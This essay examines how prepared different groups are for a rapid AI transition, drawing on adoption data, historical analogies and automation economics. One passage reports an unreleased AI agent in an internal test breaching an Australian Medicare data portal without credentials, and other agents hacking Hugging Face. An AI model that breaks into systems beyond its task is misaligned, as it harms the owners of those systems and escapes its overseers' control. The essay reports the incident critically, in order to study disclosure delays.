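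Far fewer people use AI than use the internet. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, according to Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*. The share was 28.8% in richer countries and 16.2% in poorer ones. Microsoft says the gap exists because poorer countries have less access to electricity, internet connections and basic digital skills, and because AI models have historically worked better in English, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026).

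Microsoft warns that the gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries is widening. It grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points in a single quarter, but the ratio hardly changed. Use grew by about 5% in both groups, and the rate in richer countries is still about 1.8 times the rate in poorer ones. If poorer countries keep adding 0.8 points a quarter, they will reach the richer countries' present level in about four years. That is a fairly normal delay for a consumer technology, but a fast AI transition could begin and end in that time.

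All these estimates are rough. Microsoft starts with data from Windows computers and its own products, such as Bing and Copilot, so it sees only part of the use on Apple devices and lacks consolidated data for Russia, Iran and China. Its researchers count a person who visits one of 19 AI tools a single time the same as a daily user, as Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* points out.

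Even a perfect count of AI users would be a poor guide to who could cope with an intelligence explosion. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that 49.4% of working-age Norwegians use AI, compared with 30.6% of Finns, but that gap is little reason to think Finns are much less able to withstand a crisis. The United States ranks 21st in AI use, even though most of the leading developers are based there.

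### Institutions built for ordinary adoption

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has tried to measure readiness more directly. Melina (2024), in *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*, presents its AI Preparedness Index, which covers 174 economies and has four components. DigiconAsia describes what goes into each:

- Digital infrastructure includes internet access and broadband coverage.
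- Human capital and labour market policies include technical education, workers' skills and the flexibility of the labour market.
- Innovation and economic integration include research, the spread of technology and participation in international supply chains.
- Regulation and ethics include the quality of a country's laws and how well its regulators can adapt.

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index scores economies from 0 to 1. IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* lists Singapore at 0.80, the United States at 0.77, China at 0.63, India at 0.49 and Bangladesh at 0.38. Richer countries tend to score higher because they invest more in education and training, have stronger digital networks and can support more research, according to Export Finance Australia's *Advanced economies lead the way in AI preparedness*. However, Melina reports that AI could endanger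 33% of jobs in advanced economies, compared with 18% in low-income countries.

The IMF designed the index to show how well a country could adopt AI at an ordinary pace, and some of the strengths it measures would help much less in an explosion. A flexible labour market lets a redundant accountant change occupations, provided AI has not reached the new one by the time she has retrained. Good broadband and close trade links help a country adopt AI early, which brings the benefits sooner but also exposes more of the economy to a sudden change. A regulator that can rewrite its rules in two years is quick by normal standards but would finish too late for a transition that lasted 17 months.

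The index also leaves out much of what a government would need in an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments learn to detect the start of one, write emergency plans for mass job losses and loss of control, develop ways to pause particular work in data centres, and fund better medical defences against engineered diseases. A country could score 0.80 without having done any of this. An index of readiness for an intelligence explosion would probably give most of the 174 economies similarly low scores. The United States would have one clear advantage because its government has legal authority over most of the leading developers.

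### What developers know before everyone else

Governments with good emergency plans would still need to know when to use them. Developers use their strongest systems internally first, so what governments know depends largely on what the law requires developers to report. Chan and colleagues find that existing laws either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report.

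After a leading model is released, others catch up fairly quickly. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are four months behind the best closed ones. But that lag would matter more if progress were faster. At ten times today's pace, four months would bring more progress than three years do now.

A recent case in Australia shows how slowly news can travel from a developer to a government. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) to find information about public spending on medicines. The agent ran on an unreleased model without the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (still 18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed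 to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, where it found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and retrieved non-public data.

OpenAI did not notice the Medicare incident at the time. In July, its agents hacked Hugging Face, an American technology company, and OpenAI began searching billions of past test and training runs for similar behaviour. Its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email arrived.

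About 92 days passed between the breach and the news reaching the Prime Minister's office. Nobody appears to have known about the breach for up to 54 of those days. OpenAI then knew for about 29 days before telling Australia, and the news took another nine days to pass through the government. OpenAI said it had spent the time before its email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said it had learnt to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

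Australia is considering a law that would make companies report such incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. A strict deadline could have eliminated most of the 29 days the company took to report the incident, but not the 54 days before it noticed.

The harm was small. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The portal was an old system used mainly by researchers, so the breach is weak evidence of how well Australia protects its most important computers.

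The case is more worrying as evidence that governments may not detect such breaches themselves. Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated" but agreed that Australia might not have discovered it without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, and some of them probably hadn't noticed either. The email came twelve weeks after the breach. At ten times today's pace, AI would advance as much in that time as it now does in more than two years, so a government might already face far more capable agents when it learned of a breach.

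### Are the experts ready?

Even specialists may not know what is coming. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict what AI would score by mid-2022 on a set of difficult mathematics problems. They expected about 13%, and the best system reached about 50%.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. AI researchers have also sharply revised their longer-term forecasts. In a 2022 survey, they collectively gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. In a larger survey a year later, the date for that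 same 50% chance was 2047.

Experts sometimes overestimate progress too. Steinhardt's forecasters overestimated how well AI would recognise images altered to fool it, and Yudkowsky hoped in 1999 to build a self-improving AI by 2010. Chan and colleagues also warn that an AI can score well on tests without making people more productive at real work, so a forecaster who is badly wrong about AI's test scores may be less wrong about its effect on jobs.

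For someone deciding how to prepare, though, expecting upheaval too late is usually a worse mistake than expecting it too early. Wrongly expecting it next year may leave her with more savings than she needed, which is better than having none when it comes because she expected it in 2060.

Specialists are still better informed than the general public, and many employees of AI companies own valuable shares. But they rely on the same courts, hospitals and governments as their neighbours. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote with Chan and others that "we are not sufficiently prepared".

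### Who lacks what

Workers in rich countries have usually heard of AI, and they can vote, but many have little money to fall back on. The Federal Reserve found that in 2024, 55% of American adults had set aside enough to cover three months' expenses. Even three months' savings would run out early in a transition that lasted a year or more.

Governments of poor countries have less money to protect their citizens and no authority over the leading developers. Even Australia, a rich ally of the United States, learnt of a breach through a public mailbox. A poorer government might have no security team to read such a message.

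Small organisations face a similar problem. Services Australia had a chief information security officer and staff who checked the mailbox every day, but a village clinic or a five-person company may have neither. Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, but many small ones could not afford to do much.

People who are offline are less exposed to some attacks, such as theft from online bank accounts. But they are as exposed as anyone to an epidemic, and they would be among the last to hear a warning.

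Peoples who avoid contact with outsiders are the least prepared. Survival International, a charity that campaigns for indigenous rights, counted 196 such groups in 2025, most of them in the Amazon. They live from their land and have no wages to lose to AI. But they depend on governments they have never dealt with to keep loggers and miners out, and past contact has often brought diseases to which such groups had no immunity. They cannot prepare for an intelligence explosion, so their safety depends on whether the people who protect their territory remain able and willing to do so.

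No survey covers all five kinds of preparation, so the entries below are partly judgements about what is typical of each group.

| Group | Awareness | Savings or capital | Working institutions | Defences | A say in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in rich countries | Most have heard of AI, but few know what developers use internally | Often a few months' savings and little capital | Good at ordinary speed, untested in an explosion | Mostly those of employers and the state | A vote, which counts for more where developers are based |
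| Governments of poor countries | Dependent on developers and foreign governments for news | Low tax revenue | Generally low scores on the IMF index | Few security specialists and little vaccine production | No authority over leading developers |
| Small organisations | May not notice a breach unless someone tells them | Thin reserves | Depend on the country they are in | Often no security staff | Very little |
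| People offline | Little or none | Usually little money, sometimes land | Often weak, since most live in poorer countries | Less exposed to cyberattack, fully exposed to disease | A vote in some countries, but little information |
| Isolated peoples | None | Land, but no money | Their own, plus outside protection of their territory | Distance, but no immunity to many common diseases | None |

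## What happened to earlier societies that met a sudden change they had not foreseen?

Some societies have encountered a people or a technology far more powerful than any they had known, with little or no warning. These encounters are the closest thing to historical evidence of how an intelligence explosion might affect unprepared people. Not all of them ended in disaster, and in those that did, the new technology was rarely the only cause.

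### Disease and conquest in the Americas

The worst case on record began in 1492, when Europeans reached the Americas. Nobody had counted the population before then, so scholars disagree about how many people died. In 1939 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber estimated the original population at 8.4 million. In 1966 Henry Dobyns estimated it at 90 to 112 million by multiplying the population at its lowest point by 20 or 25, which assumes a collapse of at least 95%. Ángel Rosenblat began with 13.4 million and thought the population had fallen by only about a quarter by 1650, but most scholars now accept a far larger loss. In 2019 Alexander Koch and colleagues combined the published regional estimates and arrived at about 60 million people in 1492 and a fall of about 90% by 1600.

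Smallpox and measles were new to the Americas, and nobody there was immune. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, the year after Hernán Cortés landed, and killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac after about 80 days on the throne. Aztec survivors later recalled that many of the sick starved because everyone fell ill at once and nobody could feed them. By then Spaniards had been in the Caribbean for 27 years, but the Aztecs seem to have known almost nothing about them. Better information might have helped them organise care for the sick, but it could not have given them immunity.

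Disease was only one cause of the outcome. Cortés besieged the Aztec capital with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous allies, many of whom wanted to be free of Aztec rule. On the island of Hispaniola, a colonial count in 1514 found about 26,000 people, perhaps a tenth of the number in 1492. The first recorded smallpox epidemic there did not begin until late 1518. The historian Andrés Reséndez concludes that slavery and forced labour in the gold mines caused most of the deaths before then. If he is right, much of the catastrophe resulted from what the stronger side chose to do.

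Some peoples had time to adapt. The Mapuche of southern Chile lost their early battles against Spain, but they had no single ruler for the Spanish to capture, and over the next fifty years they learned to fight on horseback. Spain recognised their independence in a 1641 treaty, and they kept it until Chile conquered them in the 1880s.

### Steel axes on Cape York

Well-meant gifts can also disrupt a society. The anthropologist Lauriston Sharp worked with Aboriginal groups on the Cape York Peninsula, in northern Australia, between 1933 and 1935. Missionaries were giving one of these groups, the Yir Yoront, large numbers of steel axes, which people valued because they lasted longer than stone ones. In *Steel axes for stone-age Australians*, Sharp (1952) argued that the steel axes were destroying the group's way of life.

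Men used to get stone axe heads from trading partners in other groups, often in exchange for spears, and this barter was one reason to attend the yearly gatherings. Older men controlled the finished axes. Anyone else had to ask to borrow one under fixed rules of kinship, and every request confirmed who had authority over whom, as the blogger Terry Dyke explains in a retelling of the study. Then the missionaries gave axes directly to women and young men. Older men, who distrusted the mission, sometimes had to borrow from the women and young men who used to borrow from them. The trading partnerships and the gatherings lost much of their purpose.

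Sharp predicted that the Yir Yoront would next abandon their totemic beliefs entirely, and that missionaries could then offer them new ones. He wrote that the axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". Each clan had totems, which are animals, objects and activities that myths connect with that clan and its land. Sharp recorded more than 220 for a single clan of about 40 people. He concluded that the system was meant to account for everything in the world, but it had no place for Europeans and their goods.

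Sharp's study became a classic, and Taylor later went to see whether its prediction had come true. *Goods and Gods* describes the fieldwork he began in 1968 at Edward River, a former mission where some Yir Yoront lived among neighbours whom Sharp had also studied. The mission had baptised some 270 people in a settlement of about 280, which seemed to support Sharp's prediction. But adults and children could recite their main totems without hesitation, and Taylor could match their sacred sites to Sharp's maps. Women also still had to borrow axes from the men who owned them.

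People had fitted the newcomers into the old myths. In one, two brothers set fire to a grass hut full of sleepers, and those who jumped out first, unburnt, became white people. People also invented new rituals. Their custom was to abandon a hut after a death, which was easy when huts were made of palm thatch. When the government began to supply proper houses, they devised a ceremony of dancing and mourning that made a dead person's house fit to live in again. Taylor thinks the anxiety Sharp saw in the 1930s was a passing worry about getting a regular supply of European goods, and that people settled it by inviting the Anglicans to found a mission.

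However, by 1988 Edward River had widespread alcohol abuse, rape, theft, neglect of children and old people, and fights that quite often ended in a killing. Taylor does not trace the causes, and after fifty years of mission and government rule it would be unreasonable to blame the axes. Sharp was wrong about belief, but the community was in serious trouble even though it had kept its beliefs. When drink caused a fight, people would say they did not have the "story" for alcohol and did not yet know how to use it.

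### Snowmobiles in Lapland

The Skolt Sámi, a reindeer-herding people of northern Finland, adopted a new technology, the snowmobile, by buying it. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto lived among them in 1958 and 1959, before the first snowmobile reached Finland, and went back afterwards, so he could compare the same community with and without snowmobiles.

Snowmobiles spread quickly among reindeer herders. *Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions* (Müller-Wille and Pelto, 1971) describes their spread mainly in Utsjoki, next to the Skolt area. Four herders there bought snowmobiles in 1962. By 1964 the machines were in general use for herding, and within four years of their arrival the reindeer sled had almost disappeared. The last man to travel by sled, who was 70, eventually bought a snowmobile too.

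The first four snowmobile buyers were young, rich and influential. Herders on skis had spent weeks at a time in the backlands and managed one or two main roundups a season. With snowmobiles, they could go home at night, hold six roundups and sell more meat. A machine cost $1,000 to $1,400 in 1969, and everyone else had to find that money or leave herding. They could hardly keep to the old methods. Helander-Renvall explains in *Logical Adaptation to Modern Technology* that it became harder and harder to take part on skis once the others had machines. Poorer herders had heard about the snowmobile as quickly as everyone else, but they lacked the capital to buy one.

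Summarising Pelto's findings in his textbook *Diffusion of Innovations*, Everett Rogers reports that the average Skolt household had 52 reindeer before the snowmobile and 12 about a decade later, and that around two-thirds of households gave up herding. The decline continued, and according to Itkonen's *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi* (2018), only 25% of the main Skolt community lived at least partly from reindeer in 2002, compared with everyone in 1951. Itkonen blames this partly on the cost of machines and partly on government policy. After Finland joined the European Union in 1995, the state began to subsidise larger herds and gave nothing to owners of fewer than 80 reindeer, although 85% of the community's herders objected.

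The snowmobile did not have this effect everywhere. Stammler (2009), in *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra?*, found no comparable upheaval among the reindeer nomads of northern Russia, who got snowmobiles in the 1970s. Distances were long, fuel and spare parts were hard to find, and the Soviet state paid herders a stable income, so they did not lose their living when a neighbour had a faster vehicle. Soviet planners did disrupt nomadic life in other ways, including a campaign to settle the nomads in villages. Nakada (2021), in *Reindeer Sleds and Snowmobiles*, studied four groups of herders in Siberia's forests and likewise concluded that snowmobiles did not always bring drastic change.

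Even in Finland there were gains. Herders had more time with their families, Sámi from different districts met more often, and herding remains central to Skolt culture, according to United Nations University's *The Skolt Sami Path to Climate Change Resilience*. But families that had sold their last reindeer got few of these benefits.

### Japan, China and the use of warning

Japan, the usual example of a country that used its warning well, still could not resist Commodore Matthew Perry's American squadron when it arrived in 1853, and it signed a treaty the next year. Dutch and Chinese traders had brought news of Britain's victory over China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, and the shogunate, Japan's military government, had promptly relaxed its standing order to fire on foreign ships. In 1852 the Dutch also told the shogunate that the American squadron was on the way.

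Japan's more impressive response came later, in 1868, when rebels overthrew the shogunate in the name of the Meiji emperor. The new government sent many of its leaders abroad to study, hired foreign engineers, introduced conscription and reformed taxes. In 1895 Japan defeated Qing China, but the victory does not by itself show that Japan had listened to the warning and China had not.

Historians disagree about why China lost to Japan in 1895. From 1861 Qing officials built arsenals and shipyards and had Western technical books translated. By the late 1880s China's northern fleet had two German-built battleships heavier than any Japanese warship. Benjamin Elman has argued that people came to see these reforms as a failure only after the defeat. China had also been through the Taiping civil war, which killed 20 million people or more, and had over ten times Japan's population. Tuan-Hwee Sng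 and Chiaki Moriguchi argue that Qing emperors kept taxes low because they could not supervise officials across so large a territory, which left the state little money to spend on modernising. On this view, both governments knew what they were facing, but Japan's was better able to pay for a response and impose it.

That success hurt many Japanese. The samurai lost their stipends in 1876, some died in a rebellion the next year, and peasants rioted against conscription. Japan also took over Taiwan and later Korea. A prepared country can therefore contain many unprepared people and be dangerous to its neighbours. Japan also had 42 years between Perry's arrival and its victory over China, whereas a fast AI transition would allow months.

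### The no-contact rule

Brazil generally avoids contact with isolated indigenous groups, who cannot prepare for it. Its agency for indigenous affairs used to send expeditions to win them over with gifts such as axes and machetes, but contact often killed large numbers of them. Across the border in Peru, about half of the Nahua died, mostly of respiratory disease, within a few years of their first sustained contact in 1984. Brazil reversed its policy in 1987. Officials now protect a group's territory, watch the group from a distance, and approach only if it seeks contact or is in serious danger. India similarly forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have long driven visitors away.

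Disease is the most urgent reason for the rule, but these groups also appear to have chosen isolation. Many avoid outsiders because their ancestors fled massacres and slavery during the rubber boom, and some shoot arrows at people who come too close. Contact is also irreversible, while a government that waits can still make contact later.

Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in *Science* in 2015 that leaving isolated groups alone does not keep them safe, because loggers and miners will eventually reach them without medical help. They wanted governments to plan contact and keep medical teams there afterwards. Survival International and other critics also expected outsiders to do the preparing, but replied that planned contact would endanger peoples who could live safely if governments protected their land.

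That principle is easier to apply to AI than the rule is. Nobody can shield a village from an engineered virus or a collapse in the price of its exports, so the nearest equivalent to the rule would be for developers everywhere to hold back. Officials cannot ask an isolated group whether it wants contact without making contact, but governments and companies can ask almost everyone else about AI, so they have less excuse for deciding on other people's behalf.

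### How far the comparison holds

These cases support the claim that benefits and social breakdown can arrive together. Steel axes and snowmobiles were better tools, and people had good reasons to want them, but they also weakened arrangements that other people depended on. An AI system that cures diseases could cause similar disruption, even for people who welcome the cures.

The comparison is weaker on the newcomer's intentions. The Aztecs had no influence over what Cortés wanted, while AI developers can at least try to shape a system's goals before they release it. If they succeed, the system will be more like the missionaries than the conquistadors. That would be a great improvement, but the missionaries meant well and still did not foresee what would happen when they gave axes to the young. A benevolent superintelligence should be much better at foreseeing such effects, and people could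 ask it to stop.

In each of these cases, the stronger party was human. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas could plead for the Indians at the Spanish court, with some effect on the law, and Japan could hire British engineers to learn what Britain knew. If humans lost control of a superintelligence, every society would be the weaker party and would have no foreign court to petition. Being better prepared than other people would matter mainly if developers kept control, because some people would then own the new machines and others would not, as in Lapland.

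An intelligence explosion would also differ from these cases in pace. A steel axe was the same ten years later, which gave people at Edward River time to find a place for it in their myths. In an intelligence explosion, the technology would keep changing while people were adapting to it. But the famous cases probably make sudden change look worse than it usually is, since people rarely retell stories in which little happened. For example, the Russian herders are much less well known than the Skolts, and Sharp's prediction is better known than Taylor's correction.

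### Would the shock itself do damage?

Some people fear that the public's reaction to AI would itself be destructive. The idea behind Yudkowsky's Future Shock Levels goes back to Alvin Toffler, who argued in *Future Shock* (1970) that too much change in too short a time makes people ill and disoriented.

In the current version of the argument, people coped with television, personal computers and smartphones because these arrived years apart. Several changes of that size might instead arrive within months and take away millions of jobs, while technology executives talk cheerfully about merging humans with machines. A basic income would replace some of the lost wages, but not the careers and familiar future people had planned on. Many would feel betrayed, and some might attack data centres and researchers. In the most extreme version of the argument, society breaks down before superintelligence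 arrives.

The evidence that rapid change harms people's health is thin. Toffler relied partly on the work of Richard Rahe, who studied whether sailors fell ill more often after many recent changes in their lives. In one study of more than 2,500 American sailors, the correlation was about 0.12, so life changes accounted for less than 2% of the variation in illness. The Covid pandemic disrupted almost everyone's life within weeks. Eric Robinson and colleagues (2022) pooled 65 studies that had followed the same people since before it began. Symptoms of poor mental health rose slightly in the spring of 2020 and were mostly back to earlier levels by the middle of the year. That is encouraging, although many governments were replacing lost wages at the time and people expected the emergency to end.

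Mass revolt is also rarer than the argument implies. People have lived with nuclear weapons and climate change for decades without rising up against them. Supporters of the argument fairly reply that neither took away millions of people's income at once. The danger therefore depends more on how many people lose their livelihoods and what help they get than on how much the technology surprises them.

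A person can take an enormous change calmly by explaining it in familiar terms, as one of Taylor's friends from Edward River did in 1971. He flew to Brisbane, his first trip in a jet and his first visit to a large city. The tall buildings confused him, and he asked whether people had made them or whether they came "from story", meaning the mythic events that shaped the land. Taylor told him that people had made them. Then they drove over a huge steel bridge, and Taylor mentioned that it was called the Story Bridge. His friend decided that it must have grown out of the ground like a mangrove, and the rest of the city no longer puzzled him. A public that explains AI to itself in familiar terms could stay just as calm, and see no reason to save money or ask its government for protection.

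## Would a faster transition hurt working people more than a slower one?

A faster transition would not necessarily put more people out of work than a slower one, but they would lose their jobs over a shorter period. Whether the timing matters depends on what people need while they are out of work and how many others need it at the same time.

### Forty jobs, lost slowly or quickly

Suppose a town has 100 workers. Automation ends 40 of their jobs, and everyone who loses one needs two years to retrain for another. If the job losses are spread over 20 years, two people lose their jobs each year and four are out of work at any time. If they are spread over two years, 20 people lose their jobs each year, and the number out of work climbs to 40 before anyone has had time to retrain. But total joblessness is 80 person-years in both cases, because each of the 40 spends two years without a job.

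Speed therefore adds to people's losses during the move from an old livelihood to a new one only when something that jobless people need runs short.

Suppose the local college can teach only four people at a time, which is just enough for the slow transition. In the fast one, most people have to wait for a place, and the last person finishes training about 20 years after the layoffs began. Total joblessness rises from 80 person-years to about 400, an average of about ten years per person. The result is similar if the college can teach everyone but local employers create only two new jobs a year.

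A faster transition also makes unemployment insurance harder to fund. If workers fund benefits equal to half of each jobless person's old wage, the slow transition costs each worker about 2% of their pay. At the peak of the fast one, every 60 workers support 40 jobless people, which costs each worker a third of their pay. A government could avoid most of this difference by borrowing during the crisis and repaying over 20 years, since the total bill is the same. Borrowing is much harder for households, because banks rarely lend much to people without a job.

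Each person needs two years' living expenses at either speed, but someone who loses her job in year 15 of the slow transition has had 15 years to save. She can also probably rely on her husband's wage. If layoffs are random, the chance that he is out of work at the same time is about 4% in the slow transition and up to 40% in the fast one.

All this assumes that the new jobs last. If automation takes them as well, people have to retrain repeatedly, and the total time they spend out of work depends directly on the pace of automation. Someone who needs two years of retraining for each job spends a tenth of her time out of work if each job lasts 18 years, and half if each lasts two. If automation reaches each new job before she has finished training for it, she never works again. In that case, a faster transition means people lose their wages sooner. After 20 years, the 40 people would have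 lost 400 years of work between them in the slow transition and 760 in the fast one.

| | Jobs lost over 20 years | Jobs lost over 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Most people out of work at once, if the new jobs last | 4 | 40 |
| Total joblessness with enough places and jobs | 80 person-years | 80 person-years |
| Total joblessness with four retraining places | 80 person-years | about 400 person-years |
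| Peak cost to those still working of replacing half the lost wages | 2% of pay | 33% of pay |
| Work lost by year 20 if there are no new jobs | 400 person-years | 760 person-years |

### How long displaced workers took to recover

Real workers have often needed far longer than two years. The best-studied recent case is the China shock, the rapid growth of Chinese imports into the United States from the early 1990s. David Autor and colleagues used Social Security records to compare workers whose industries faced a lot of new Chinese competition with similar workers whose industries faced little. An American industry might have been shrinking for other reasons, so they isolated China's effect by using the growth in Chinese imports for the same industry in other rich countries. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) summarises the finding that, between 1992 and 2007, the average exposed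 manufacturing worker lost a total of about half a year's pay compared with workers who faced no Chinese competition.

The average loss of half a year's pay over 16 years understates the harm to displaced workers, because it includes many people whose own jobs were never in danger. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that the jobs China actually displaced made up about 1.6% of American employment, and that the people in those jobs lost 10 to 12% of their lifetime standard of living. To explain why incomes recovered so slowly, they need to assume that only 1.8% of these workers moved to equally good work each year. At that rate, more than half of those who hadn't retired would still be waiting after 35 years. For workers in routine jobs that computers and robots took over after 1985, the rate is 2.7%. People changed jobs much more often than this, but often without getting their old pay back.

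Workers who lost income to Chinese competition also got little help. For every dollar they lost, government transfers of all kinds replaced about ten cents, including less than one cent from the federal programme meant for people in their position.

The China shock shows how long recovery can take, but it doesn't isolate the effect of many people losing their jobs at once. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) came closer to measuring that by studying American men who had lost steady jobs in mass layoffs. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% eventually lost earnings worth 1.4 years of their old pay, while those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years' worth. The queue in the example seems to be real, and a long one roughly doubles the lost earnings. But unemployment in a recession comes from weak spending, and an AI boom might create jobs faster than a recession does.

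In the 1920s, operating a telephone switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was replacing operators with dialling equipment one exchange at a time, so the change came overnight in each town but took decades across the country. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) compared cities that converted in different years. After a conversion, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80%, yet young women who came of age later were as likely to have a job as those before them. They became typists, secretaries and waitresses instead. But a decade later, women who had been operators at the time of the conversion were more likely than operators in unconverted cities to have left paid work or to be in a lower-paid occupation.

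Operators were a small share of all workers, and typing jobs were not disappearing at the same time. The case shows that a local labour market can absorb the sudden loss of one occupation, though most of the harm falls on the people already in it. It is much weaker evidence about a sudden loss of many occupations everywhere, because people from other occupations, such as typists, would be looking for work too.

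A slow transition can also be hard on workers. Robert Allen (2009) calculated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Other historians dispute the timing, and wages start to rise earlier in Gregory Clark's series. But if Allen is roughly right, someone who started work in 1790 could have grown old before wages caught up, even though output per worker was growing by only about 0.6% a year. That person would have had time to adjust, but few better-paid jobs to move into.

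### The economic case for slowing adoption

Economists have tried to calculate how fast a disruptive technology should spread. Lehr and Restrepo model an economy as a set of islands, each representing a type of job. A technology arrives that can do the work of some islands. As its cost falls, wages on those islands fall too, while wages on the others rise. Workers leave the disrupted islands at a steady rate, and nobody could have insured against the disruption. In the long run everyone earns more than before, so people lose only during the transition.

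They conclude that a government should tax the technology at first and then phase the tax out. Each group of workers contributes to the best tax rate the amount

(ℓw/m) × (χ/χ̄ − 1) × ε

where ℓw is the group's total wages, m is spending on the technology, χ/χ̄ is the value to society of giving the group an extra dollar compared with giving it to the average person, and ε is the percentage by which the group's wage falls when use of the technology rises by 1%. To take invented numbers, suppose a group's wages equal spending on the technology, an extra dollar is worth 50% more in its members' hands, and ε is 0.2. The group then adds 10 percentage points to the tax. As people leave for better jobs, ℓ shrinks and the tax fades away.

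Lehr and Restrepo estimate that the best tax on automating routine jobs would have started at roughly 7 to 16%. Automation without the tax made displaced workers 1 to 3% worse off over their lifetimes. The tax would have improved their outcome by 2 to 4 percentage points, enough to turn most of the losses into gains, but left everyone else 1 or 2 points worse off. The best tax on Chinese imports would have been similar, but it would have offset only 1 to 3 points of a much larger loss.

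If workers can save, the best policy is to hold the technology back almost entirely for about five years, so that they can save money and start moving to other work. Lehr and Restrepo point out that this is equivalent to announcing the technology in advance and promising to wait. The delay helps only people who know they have this time to prepare.

The same model produces a different result for slowing invention. Lehr and Restrepo calculated that if the technology had improved 50% more slowly, with no taxes, overall welfare would have been 0.42% lower in the case of routine jobs and 0.05% lower in the case of Chinese imports. A small tax mainly discourages uses that barely save any money, and it raises revenue that the government can hand out, whereas slower invention makes every use more expensive without raising any revenue. Once the best taxes are in place, faster invention always increases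 welfare in their model.

This is a good reason not to treat "slow down AI" as a single policy. Slowing the use of AI in workplaces could help displaced workers even where slowing AI research would not. But Lehr and Restrepo studied changes that took about two decades, in an economy where people could always move to kinds of work that had not been disrupted. Their conclusion also depends on a government that can set the right tax for each technology and keep adjusting it, which would be difficult in a fast transition.

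Opponents can also stop a gradual policy before it is complete. In 1990 Colombia planned to open its economy to trade step by step, but the government feared that this would happen, so it cut its average effective tariff from about 75% to about 30% in two years. Lehr and Restrepo find that it should have kept a quarter of the original protection until 2000. They estimate that 3% of displaced workers moved into new industries each year, and the sudden cut would have been best for welfare only if 20% had. They do not count the risk that opponents would have stopped a slower reform, which could make the fast one better.

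Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, reach a stronger conclusion, that slowing automation can make the economy more efficient even if the government has no interest in fairness. Displaced workers need time to move to a new occupation, often with a spell of unemployment and a permanent loss of skill, and they cannot borrow much against the better wages they expect later. A dollar this year is therefore worth far more to them than a dollar in ten years. A firm deciding whether to automate ignores this and discounts future profits at the market rate of interest, so it automates too early, when the workers it displaces most need income.

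Beraja and Zorzi matched their model to American wages in routine and non-routine jobs since 1980. In the model, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without intervention and in 22 years under the best policy. That policy is a tax on investment in automation that starts at about 5%, rises to nearly 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80% in lifetime consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that giving displaced workers the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 per worker.

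The 0.20% gain is small and uncertain. In the 2022 working paper of the same title, Beraja and Zorzi put the overall gain at 4%, twenty times as much. They conclude in both versions that automation goes too fast, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about either number as a measure of how much that matters.

Beraja and Zorzi report in a footnote to their published paper that the gains from slowing automation are larger when the wage gap between automated and other workers opens faster than it did in the American data. In their main calculation, the gap takes 15 years to reach half its final size. Nobody has published a version in which it takes one year, but the footnote suggests that slowing adoption would then be worth considerably more than 0.20%, as long as there were still jobs for people to move into.

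### A race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what happens to wages when those jobs start to run out. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can perform every task humans can. They break work down into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As automation moves up the ranking, machines become able to do tasks that only people could do before, though people can still do them too.

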